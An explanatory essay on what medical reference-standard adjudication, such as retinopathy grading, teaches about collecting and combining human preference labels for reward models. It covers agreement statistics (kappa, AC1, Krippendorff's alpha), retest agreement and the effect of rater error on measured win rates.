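# What medical label adjudication can teach the collection of human preference data

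## How medical labels and preference labels are made

A label is a judgment that a person attaches to an item to train or test a computer model. A radiologist produces a label by marking a scan as showing a tumour, and a contractor produces one by picking the better of two chatbot answers. People who give labels are called raters, and they often disagree about the same item, both in hospitals and in AI companies.

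Medicine has dealt with this for a long time, because researchers need something to compare a diagnostic test's results with to measure how good the test is. They call the label they treat as correct the reference standard. Sometimes a biopsy or the later course of the disease supplies it. Where neither is available, doctors have to build it from expert opinions. When those opinions conflict, they need adjudication, which is a set procedure for turning conflicting labels on one item into a final label.

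AI developers have a similar need. They ask people to compare answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots, and use the comparisons to train other models. Which medical practices would improve this preference data, and what would they cost? Which would not make sense because a preference differs too much from a diagnosis?

### From a photograph to a grade

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This disease, diabetic retinopathy, can cause loss of sight, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and raters grade the photographs for signs of it. A common scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, in which abnormal new vessels have begun to grow. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular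 Edema Disease Severity Scales* (2002), some thirty ophthalmologists agreed on the scale around a workshop that year, by giving their views individually and pooling them statistically. They tied the grades to the risk of the disease getting worse, as measured in earlier studies of patients.

Screening programmes commonly refer patients with moderate or worse disease, so the line between mild and moderate matters a great deal. FutureLearn's *Stages of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a course page for health workers, defines mild disease as microaneurysms only. These are tiny bulges in the vessel walls that look like red dots. If the photograph also shows a haemorrhage, a spot of leaked blood, the grade is moderate. A patient with mild disease needs no referral and is examined again in six to twelve months.

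*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at Google resolved disagreements between specialists grading photographs of the retina. Three retinal specialists first graded each photograph alone. Suppose a photograph has one doubtful red dot, which two of them take for a microaneurysm and grade "mild", while the third takes it for a haemorrhage and grades "moderate". A majority vote, which uses the grade most raters gave independently, would label the photograph mild without further review. The team instead returned every photograph with any disagreement to all three specialists, who reviewed it partly in their own time and partly in live sessions until they agreed. The third specialist might persuade the other two. Or one of the three might recognise the dot as dust on the camera lens, which leaves the same mark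 on many photographs, and the final grade would be no retinopathy.

Other teams settle disagreements with less discussion. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), two specialists took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still differed after three rounds, the photograph went to a senior specialist. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study from Liberia, two optometrists graded everything and a senior ophthalmologist decided only the cases on which they differed. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a single ophthalmologist set the reference standard, so there was no second rater whose disagreement would need adjudicating.

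Developers use the finished labels at three stages. In training, they adjust a model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. In tuning, they choose among versions and settings, such as the resolution of the images. In testing, they measure how well the chosen version does on new photographs. Krause and colleagues trained on more than 1.6 million photographs and adjudicated none of them. They kept adjudication, which costs more, for the 3,737 photographs they used for tuning, roughly one for every 450 in training, and the 1,958 they used for testing.

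### From a prompt to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two model answers to it, and a label marking which answer a rater prefers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, was released with about 40,000 such pairs and the instructions given to raters, so readers can trace most of the steps that produced a pair. The prompts came from logs of real chatbot conversations, and two different models answered each one.

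In one example from Wang and colleagues' instructions, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. The first answer says Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and the second says England won on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won on 14 July in Berlin, so the first answer has two errors, the date and the city, while the second has only one, the winner. Wang and colleagues told raters to prefer the first answer anyway, because the user wanted to know the winner.

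Three to five raters judge each pair independently. They choose a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option of zero, and justify it in a sentence or two. They can also declare that neither answer is valid, and a single such vote removes the pair. Wang and colleagues then keep the three scores that lie closest together. They drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and otherwise average them and round to a whole number.

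Some invented scores show how this affects a dissenting rater. If four raters give the football pair −3, −2, −2 and +1, the +1 is discarded, the rest average −2.33, and the final label is −2. If only three raters score it, and they give −2, −2 and +1, there is no spare score to discard, so the whole pair is discarded. Three milder scores of −1, −1 and +1 average −0.33, which rounds to a tie, and Wang and colleagues leave ties out of training. A majority vote would have kept the pair in all three cases and chosen the first answer.

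The surviving pairs train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. No rater ever supplies the correct score. The method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on an early model of this kind, is to turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(answer A preferred to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

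Here r is the score for an answer to the given prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability across all the pairs. In this basic form, the calculation ignores how a label was made, so it applies the same rule to a pair on which five careful raters agreed and a pair that one tired rater got backwards.

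Raters take no part in the last step. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. OpenAI had about 40 contractors, whose rankings covered some 33,000 prompts. It then ran this last step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the contractors' errors could affect those answers too, through the reward model.

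Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model itself to raise the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) contrasts this method with training a reward model first.

Language models now give some preference labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines a set that people labelled with a much larger one that language models labelled under human guidance.

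### The two workflows side by side

| | Retinal photograph (Krause and colleagues) | Preference pair (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Retina specialists for tuning and testing; ophthalmologists, trainees and screening-centre staff for training | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, with a relevant degree for science, work experience for code, fluency for other languages |
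| Raters per item | Three for tuning and testing | Three to five |
| Instructions | A published clinical scale | Guidelines with criteria in order of priority |
| When raters differ | Review until all three agree | Removal of the outlying score or the whole pair |
| Possible outside check | Another kind of scan; later disease | A web search for facts; nothing obvious for taste |
| Main use of the final label | Choosing and testing a model | Training a reward model |

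Both kinds of label come from about the same number of raters, and the preference raters are not untrained. The two processes differ more in what happens after a disagreement. While discussing their disagreements, the three retina specialists found that the grading scale was unclear in places, such as whether a photograph with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe. They agreed on sharper boundaries within the official definitions, which improved the instructions as well as the label. The preference raters also write down their reasons, but the filter uses only their scores.

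External verification, meaning evidence from outside the raters' opinions, is available but incomplete for both medical and preference labels. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* leaves out macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, because flat photographs cannot reliably show the retina's thickness. Detecting the condition reliably requires stereoscopic images or optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Such a scan could prove three specialists wrong even if they agreed about a photograph. The severity grade can be checked more slowly. Its designers tied it to the risk of worse disease, so the later health of many patients can show whether the grades predict that risk, although it will rarely settle what one red dot was. For preference labels, a match report is enough to check the football question.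 Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the web, though not to use language models, but a search cannot settle which of two sound explanations is more pleasant to read.

The contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* did not write most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted and could guess wrong. An ophthalmologist, by contrast, can grade a photograph without knowing what the patient wants.

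### Why raters differ

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. Their paper, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguishes five sources of problems with labels, three of which matter most for adjudication.

Some labels are mistakes because the rater did not follow the instructions. For example, a specialist may overlook a microaneurysm, or a person comparing answers may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about the latter.

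When instructions are unclear, a rater may do everything right and still lack the information to choose a label. Some of the specialists who worked with Krause and colleagues counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina as a reason for referral, while others counted only those within one. (The disc is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.) Two specialists could therefore see the same deposits and disagree about referral. The project used the two-diameter rule for its tuning photographs and the one-diameter rule for its test. Raters of chatbot answers face the same difficulty if nobody has told them whether to prefer longer answers.

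Raters can also disagree because their values or tastes differ. This is common in preference data, but it happens in medicine too. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues report that in ambiguous cases their specialists leaned towards finding disease, because the photographs came from a screening programme. That choice assumes a missed case is worse than a wasted appointment, and specialists in a country with very few ophthalmologists could reasonably lean the other way.

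The remaining two sources in Harvey and colleagues are items with too little information for any label and raters unsuited to the task, such as an AI system used in place of people to judge matters of taste. Both workflows try to catch unusable items early. The optometrists in Liberia first decide whether a photograph is good enough to grade, and Wang and colleagues had raters flag and skip prompts that the models could not have handled. Raters also had to skip requests for medical advice.

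The remedy for a disagreement depends on its source. A second look can correct a mistake. If an instruction was unclear, it needs rewriting, and raters have to label the affected items again. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for differences of value too. That can work, but writing such an instruction means choosing one side. They also cite a study of managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work and refused to pay for it. Doing so does nothing to repair a vague instruction. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources differently, putting a rater's errors and preferences into one class. That may suit statistical modelling, but it is awkward for adjudication, because a developer will want to correct an error and may want to keep a preference.

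### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

The meaning of a disagreement also depends on the raters' task. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of task. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one written standard whether or not they agree with it. For example, they might judge whether a tweet meets detailed criteria for hate speech. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, as in a survey. They might say whether they personally feel the same tweet is hateful.

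Under a prescriptive task, a disagreement shows that someone misapplied the standard or that the standard has a gap, both of which can be fixed. Under a descriptive task, a disagreement may be a slip or a real difference of opinion, which the task is meant to record, and the labels alone do not show which it is. Taking a majority vote on a descriptive task therefore discards part of the data that the researchers wanted. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind of task better in general, but they criticize datasets whose makers never chose between them.

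Retinal grading is prescriptive, despite any gaps in its scale. Preference data is harder to place. Wang and colleagues give raters a written standard that puts overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, but let them follow their own preference for simpler or more complex language when two answers are otherwise equal. HPDv3, the dataset of image preferences behind the scoring model in *HPSv3* (2025), is more descriptive. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main part of the dataset, and they had no fixed standard to follow because the paper treats taste as subjective. However, to take part, raters had to match at least 16 of 20 sample judgments from a set labelled by professional artists, and only pairs with a confidence level above 95% among the raters were used in training, so the model learned from opinions that nearly all raters shared.

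## Measuring agreement: kappa and its pitfalls

Before a team can choose how to resolve disagreements, it needs to know how many there are. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. But two raters can agree often without looking at the items. Suppose two people each roll a ten-sided die for every photograph, labeling it "diseased" on a one and "healthy" otherwise. They will both say "healthy" for about 81% of the photographs and "diseased" for about 1%, so they will agree about 82% of the time.

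In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this, called kappa. Let p_o be the observed agreement. To find p_e, the agreement expected by chance, take the share of items that each rater labels positive, a for the first rater and b for the second. If their labels had nothing to do with each other, both would say "positive" on a share ab of the items and both would say "negative" on a share (1 − a)(1 − b). So:

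p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The raters beat chance by p_o − p_e. The most they could have beaten it by is 1 − p_e, because agreement cannot exceed 100%. Kappa is the first quantity as a share of the second:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it. With more than two categories, p_e is the sum of one product per category: the share of items the first rater puts in that category times the share the second rater puts there.

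### The prevalence paradox

Imagine that two doctors check 100 photographs for a rare sign and another 100 for a common one. Both times they agree on 90.

| | Rare sign | Common sign |
|---|---|---|
| Both say present | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first doctor says present | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second doctor says present | 5 | 5 |
| Both say absent | 85 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
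| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

For the rare sign, each doctor says "present" 10 times, so p_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. For the common sign, each says "present" 50 times, so p_e is 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Kappa is nearly twice as high for the common sign, even though the doctors disagreed on ten photographs in each set.

Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to this effect in 1990, and it became known as the prevalence paradox. *The Kappa Statistic in Reliability Studies* (Sim and Wright, 2005) gives a real example in which two clinicians examined 39 patients for a sideways shift of the spine. They agreed on 30 patients (77%), but kappa was only 0.18, because in 28 of those 30 cases they agreed that the shift was present.

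In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that kappa is flawed because it varies with how common a condition is. Gwet shows that if raters are equally accurate on positive and negative cases, their raw agreement depends only on that accuracy. By Gwet's formula, two raters who are each right 95% of the time get a kappa of 0.81 if half the patients have the condition, 0.61 if a tenth do, and 0.14 if one in a hundred does.

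But the labels from those raters really are less useful when the condition is rare. Among 1,000 patients of whom 10 are ill, a rater who is right 95% of the time will label about 59 as positive, and fewer than 10 of those will be ill. A kappa of 0.14 is a useful warning to anyone planning to train a model on the positive labels. Kappa describes how well the labels distinguish the items in one collection, so it is a poor measure of a rater's skill and should not be applied to a collection with a different mix of cases.

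Statisticians have proposed several remedies. Cicchetti and Feinstein's own was to report agreement on positives and negatives separately, according to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014). For the rare sign, the two doctors gave 20 "present" labels in total, and 10 of those (50%) matched the other doctor's label. They gave 180 "absent" labels, of which 170 (94%) matched. For the common sign, both figures are 90%. This remedy is probably the most useful because it shows whether agreement is weaker on positives or negatives, and it requires no assumptions about chance agreement.

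Another remedy, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, equals 2p_o − 1. It only rescales raw agreement, so it is 0.80 for both signs. Sim and Wright consider it uninformative by itself because it describes a hypothetical set of patients in which the sign is neither rare nor common.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, defines chance agreement differently. It assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses by tossing a fair coin, and that two raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guessed. Guesses would split the labels evenly, so Gwet treats an uneven split as evidence that the raters rarely guessed. If π is the average share of positive labels, the estimate of chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), which replaces p_e in the formula for kappa. For the rare sign, this estimate is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. For the common sign, AC1 is 0.80, so AC1 ranks the two sets of labels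 in the opposite order from kappa.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 uses 2π(1 − π) as the probability of chance agreement, when it is the probability that two unrelated raters will disagree. In their example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative. Their 80% agreement is the lowest possible with those totals, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's proof that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because the "true" value in the proof comes from Gwet's own model of coin tosses.

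This objection matters in practice because the dice rollers get an AC1 of 0.78, although their labels contain no information. A tired rater who has noticed that most photographs are healthy, and clicks "healthy" when in doubt, behaves more like a dice roller than like someone tossing a fair coin. A project would want its agreement figure to reveal such guessing. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, Bangdiwala's own B-statistic, but the dice rollers would score 0.80 on that too.

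For the same percentage agreement, kappa can also be higher when one rater applies a label much more often than the other. Sim and Wright construct two tables of 100 patients, each with 56% agreement. In the first, the disagreements split almost evenly, 21 against 23, and kappa is 0.12. In the second, one clinician says "present" for 35 patients and the other for 67, so the disagreements split 6 against 38. Kappa rises to 0.20 because raters with such different habits would agree less often by chance. A team that looked only at kappa would think the second pair slightly better and would miss a threshold disagreement, in which raters see the same thing but put the boundary between two categories in different places. Clearer instructions could probably fix that.

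### Grades, scores and groups of raters

The basic kappa treats all disagreements alike. On an ordered scale, such as the five grades of diabetic retinopathy, confusing "none" with "proliferative" is much worse than confusing "none" with "mild". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and then applies the same formula to the average credit. If two labels are d steps apart on a scale of k grades, linear weighting gives a credit of 1 − d/(k − 1), and quadratic weighting gives 1 − d²/(k − 1)². For 100 invented pairs of pain ratings on a four-grade scale, Sim and Wright calculate a kappa of 0.55 without weights, 0.61 with linear weights and 0.67 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the weights.

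Weights can also hide the disagreement that matters most. With five grades and quadratic weights, a split between mild and moderate retinopathy gets a credit of 0.94, almost as much as full agreement, even though it decides whether the patient is referred. It is safer to also calculate an unweighted kappa for "refer" against "do not refer". The scores from −3 to +3 that Wang and colleagues collected for preference pairs have a similar problem. Raters who give −1 and +1 prefer different answers, while raters who give +1 and +3 prefer the same one. Weights based on the distance between scores treat both disagreements as equally serious, because each is two points wide.

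Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups, and different raters can label different items as long as each item gets the same number of labels. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of raters who agree. If three raters split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. Observed agreement, p_o, is the average over all items, and expected agreement, p_e, is the sum of the squares of the categories' overall shares. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among three language models that sorted criteria for grading medical answers into factual, procedural and normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but most of the criteria were labeled normative, so expected agreement was 65% and kappa was only about 0.43.

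Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It allows any number of raters, gaps in the data, and categories, ranks or numerical scores. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two people label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1. The probability that two labels drawn at random from the 20 differ is D_e = 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. The observed disagreement D_o is 0.4, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, which means that 60% agreement is barely better than shuffling in this case.

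For numbers or ranks, alpha weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the labels, and the user has to choose how to measure distance. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people label 12 items, with some labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, chose alpha because different radiologists read different chest X-rays in their study. In preference datasets with large pools of raters and three to five labels per item, different raters also label different items. But the prevalence paradox affects alpha too. Alpha is 0.45 for the rare sign in the table above, and in Duggan and colleagues' study it was about 0.3 for some radiographic findings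 on which readers agreed more than 70% of the time.

When raters score on a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, sorting the scores into categories throws information away. The usual measure for such scores is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. If differences between items have a variance of 3, and differences between raters scoring the same item add 1, the intraclass correlation for a single rater is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Averaging three independent raters cuts their part of the variance to a third and raises the figure to 0.90, so a paper should state whether its figure is for one rater or an average. It should also state whether a rater who always scores five points higher than the others counts as disagreeing, since some versions of the measure ignore constant gaps.

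The intraclass correlation falls when the items are very alike, even if the raters have not changed, because there is less real variation for them to detect. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, note that kappa is the direct counterpart of this correlation for categories. This helps explain the prevalence paradox, because the items in a collection are also very alike when 90% of the photographs show no disease.

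None of this has produced a consensus. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data.

### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Many papers describe kappa values in words. On the usual scale, a kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced these labels to keep their wording consistent while they discussed one example, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" in the same passage.

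In the example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients, and sorted them into four classes from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. From the published counts, kappa for the Winnipeg patients is 0.208, almost exactly on the line between "slight" and "fair". Which word applies hardly matters, and it is more useful to know that the Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of those 149 patients certain cases, while the New Orleans neurologist called only 44 certain.

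The bands don't account for the consequences of an error. A kappa of 0.6 might be good enough for a million photographs used to train a model, but far too low for the few thousand used to test whether the model is safe. The bands also don't account for anything else that affects kappa, including the number of categories, the weights and the mix of cases. They are even more misleading when researchers apply them to other coefficients. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same set of personality disorder diagnoses, so the bands rate agreement as "moderate" on the first measure and "substantial" on the second. Vach and Gerke say that researchers should not use the bands for AC1.

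### Kappa for preference pairs

A preference label that says "first" or "second" is a simpler case. If the developer randomises the order of the answers and allows no ties, the better answer comes first about half the time. Unless raters favour one position, each will choose "first" for about half the pairs, so expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the formula reduces to:

κ = (p_o − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p_o − 1

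When two-way preference labels are balanced, kappa, prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1 all use a chance agreement of one half. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, all three coefficients are therefore 0.46, so the long argument over which one to use has little bearing on these labels. Kappa also adds no information here, since it can be calculated from the raw agreement. It is still worth reporting, because readers may think 73% is better than it is if they forget that random labels would agree 50% of the time.

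The way a developer records the labels can bring the paradox back. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from an old model and one from a new model. They both prefer the new model's answer on 85 pairs and the old model's on 5, and they split on the other 10. If the developer records the labels by model, the numbers are the same as for the rare sign, and kappa is 0.44. If the developer records the same judgments by position on a randomised screen, the 90 agreements divide into roughly 45 for "first" and 45 for "second", and kappa is 0.80. The lower figure measures how well the raters agree about *which* pairs the old model won, and the higher one measures how reliably they pick the same answer. The higher figure is the relevant one for training a reward model, which learns from the chosen answer without being told which model wrote it.

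### Two explanations of 73% agreement

Even a correct kappa leaves open why raters disagree. Take the 73% again, and suppose first that every pair has a better answer and every rater tries to pick it but slips 16% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.706 + 0.026 = 0.73

Suppose instead that raters never make mistakes. For each pair of answers, 84% of people prefer one and 16% prefer the other, with different people in the minority each time. Two randomly chosen raters agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which again has a probability of 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%.

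Adding more raters would not help to tell the two explanations apart. With five raters per pair, both predict a unanimous vote on about 42% of pairs and the same number of four-to-one and three-to-two splits. Training a reward model on the labels would not help either. Under both explanations, 84% of labels favour the same answer, so training pushes the two answers' scores about 1.7 points apart. If the minority were always the same people, comparing raters would reveal them, because they would agree with each other and never with the rest. But when the minority changes from pair to pair, the explanations can be told apart only if each rater labels some pairs again.

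Retest agreement is how often a rater gives an item the same label on a later occasion. Raters who slip at random on 16% of pairs each time give the same label twice if they are right both times or wrong both times, so their retest agreement is also 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. Raters with stable opinions repeat every label, so their retest agreement is 100%.

Real raters probably do some of both. Let A be the agreement between raters, R the retest agreement, m the share of people in the stable minority on each pair and s the rate of random slips. If m and s are the same for every pair, then:

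2R − 1 = (1 − 2s)²

2A − 1 = (1 − 2m)² (2R − 1)

With A at 73% and R at 86%, the first equation gives a slip rate of about 8% and the second gives a minority of about 10%. These figures are rough because actual pairs vary in difficulty, but we could not estimate them at all without R. Borgohain and Mariathas had this problem when they analyzed physicians' grades of AI answers to health questions. Most of the variation in the grades remained unexplained, a mixture of physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and each physician's own inconsistency. They could not separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice.

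Whether adjudication is worth paying for depends on why raters disagree. A second look or a vote can correct slips, but it doesn't make a label more accurate when the disagreement reflects stable and legitimate preferences.

A high retest figure does not prove that a disagreement is about taste, though. A rater who always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will make the same mistake twice, and only external verification can expose it. The retinal specialists who used different rules to measure from the centre of the retina would also have repeated their labels, but they needed a clearer instruction. Retesting can only separate unstable disagreements, which are mostly slips, from stable ones, which need a closer look.

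Sim and Wright warn that when raters label the same items twice, those who remember their first label tend to repeat it, especially when they are unsure, which makes them look more consistent than they are. They cite a usual gap of 2 to 14 days between ratings, and suggest making the gap as long as possible and shuffling the items. For preference pairs, it would also make sense to swap the order of the two answers the second time, so that a rater who habitually picks the first answer would reverse their choice.

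### What a preference dataset should report

A study should first report raw agreement, calculated from the labels as raters gave them. Agreement calculated only from the scores left after a filter like Wang and colleagues' would greatly overstate how much raters agree. A table of how often each combination of labels occurred lets readers calculate any coefficient they prefer.

Reports of agreement should include a chance-corrected figure and state which coefficient was used, any weights, and whether the labels record the preferred response's position or the model that produced it. Krippendorff's alpha is a reasonable default when the number of raters varies between response pairs.

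Measuring retest agreement requires only a sample of the pairs. The dataset's documentation should include the time between the two ratings and whether the order of the answers changed.

All of these figures need confidence intervals. If two raters agree on 73% of 400 independent pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 77%, which for kappa means from 0.37 to 0.55. With 100 pairs it would be twice as wide. That is enough to tell a retest agreement of 73% from one of 100%, but not to estimate a mixture precisely. Gwet points out that older formulas for the uncertainty of these coefficients assume that the raters' labels are independent, which is hardly plausible when the raters agree. Labels from the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 400 labels from ten people carry less information than 400 from 400 people. One solution is to recalculate the figure many times on random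 resamples of both the raters and the pairs, and report how much it varies.

Allowing ties changes the agreement expected by chance, and therefore kappa. If each rater calls 20% of pairs a tie and divides the rest evenly, expected agreement drops from 50% to 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36%, and the same 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.58 instead of 0.46. Dropping every pair that anyone called a tie will usually raise agreement too, because it removes the close calls. Developers should therefore publish the share of ties and calculate agreement both with "tie" as a third category and without those pairs.

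## The theory of combining several raters

The simplest way to combine labels is to count votes. Organisers of clinical trials often do this to decide whether a patient had a relapse, a heart attack or some other event. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, calculated how much the extra doctors help. Suppose three doctors each report an event in 10% of the patients who had none, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

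3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Three doctors therefore cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If they always gave the same answer, the rate would stay at 10%. Real raters fall between these two cases. The table applies the model of correlated errors from Kahan and colleagues' simulations to one, three and five raters. A correlation of 0.5 means that when one rater gets an item wrong, another has a 55% chance of getting it wrong too, instead of 10%.

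| Raters voting | 10% error, independent | 10% error, correlation 0.5 | 16% error, independent | 30% error, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 6.9% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 16.3% |

Kahan and colleagues simulated a trial of 1,000 patients that would have an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's effect if every label were right. With one doctor who errs 20% of the time, the chance fell to about 40%. Using three doctors raised it to 56% when the correlation between their errors was 0.1, but made almost no difference when the correlation was 0.9. Even at 0.1, going from five doctors to seven added only 3.7 percentage points. They conclude that using more than three raters will rarely bring much benefit.

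That conclusion rests partly on published agreement (kappa) of 0.50 to 0.83 between doctors who read videos of the colon. Kahan and colleagues treat these values as the correlation between errors in their simulation, but kappa is also high when raters agree because they are right. Two doctors who err independently on 10% of patients have a kappa of 0.64 if half the patients are ill, even though a vote would help them as much as it possibly could. To find out whether its raters make the same mistakes, a team needs some externally verified items. The advice to stop at three raters is sound if they err 10% of the time, but less so if they err 30% of the time. In simulations of image labelling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that the gains flattened only beyond six to eight raters.

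Preference raters can make the same mistakes for several reasons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that a label's accuracy depends on both the rater's ability and the difference in quality between the two answers, so errors are concentrated on pairs of similar quality. Suppose raters never err on 60% of pairs and each has an independent 40% chance of erring on the rest. A majority vote of three would lower the average error rate from 16% to only 14%, compared with 6.9% if every pair had the same 16% chance of error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also argues that the effects of distress among raters can survive averaging over a large dataset if many of them work under the same conditions, although its numbers are illustrative.

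Discussion can change both the error rate and the correlation between raters. In Kahan and colleagues' simulations, a panel that talked before voting did better if talking reduced individual errors. But a very large rise in correlation, as when everyone follows one dominant member, sometimes outweighed a small reduction in errors.

### How errors shrink a difference

Wrong labels do more than add noise to a comparison. They also pull the measured difference towards zero. If φ is the share of non-events that doctors label as events, and θ is the share of events that they miss, then on average:

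measured difference = true difference × (1 − φ − θ)

Kahan and colleagues give the example of a treatment that changes the rate of an event by 20 percentage points. The trial will measure a change of 18 points on average if both error rates are 5%, but only 14 if both are 15%.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives a matching result for two classifiers. If a share q of the test labels is correct, the expected gap between the classifiers' measured accuracies is 2q − 1 times the true gap. This is the trial formula with both error rates equal to 1 − q.

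The same arithmetic applies to win rates. Suppose a new model gives the better answer on 60% of prompts and an old model on 40%, a margin of 20 points. Raters who err on 16% of pairs will choose the new model's answer on 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 56.8% of prompts. The measured margin drops to 13.6 points, or 68% of the true one. A majority vote of three independent raters would raise it to 17.3 points. Collecting more pairs with one label each would estimate the 13.6-point margin more precisely but would not bring it closer to 20.

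This holds only if errors are equally likely whichever model is better. That is plausible in a medical trial, where doctors usually do not know who received the treatment. Hiding the models' names does less for preference labels, because one model may write longer answers and raters may favour length. Such a bias can enlarge a margin or reverse it. The formula also assumes that the 16% are mistakes. If they are the stable tastes of a minority, 56.8% needs no correction as an estimate of how often a randomly chosen person would prefer the new model.

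### Calling in a third rater

In a tie-break, two raters label every item and a third labels only those on which they differ. When there are two possible labels, this gives the same result as a majority vote among three raters. If the first two agree, the third could not have changed the majority, and if they differ, the third decides. This holds as long as the third rater would have given the same label in a full vote, so the raters have to be equally good and blind to each other's labels. A third rater who knows that an item is disputed may judge it differently.

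Two raters who each mislabel 16% of items agree on 73% of them, as in the earlier example, so the third rater labels only the other 27%. The tie-break therefore uses an average of 2.27 labels per item instead of 3, and the final error is 6.9% either way.

If the third rater is a specialist who is wrong on only 5% of the disputed items, the final error drops to 3.9%. Most of the remaining error comes from the 2.6% of items that the first two raters both get wrong, which the specialist never sees.

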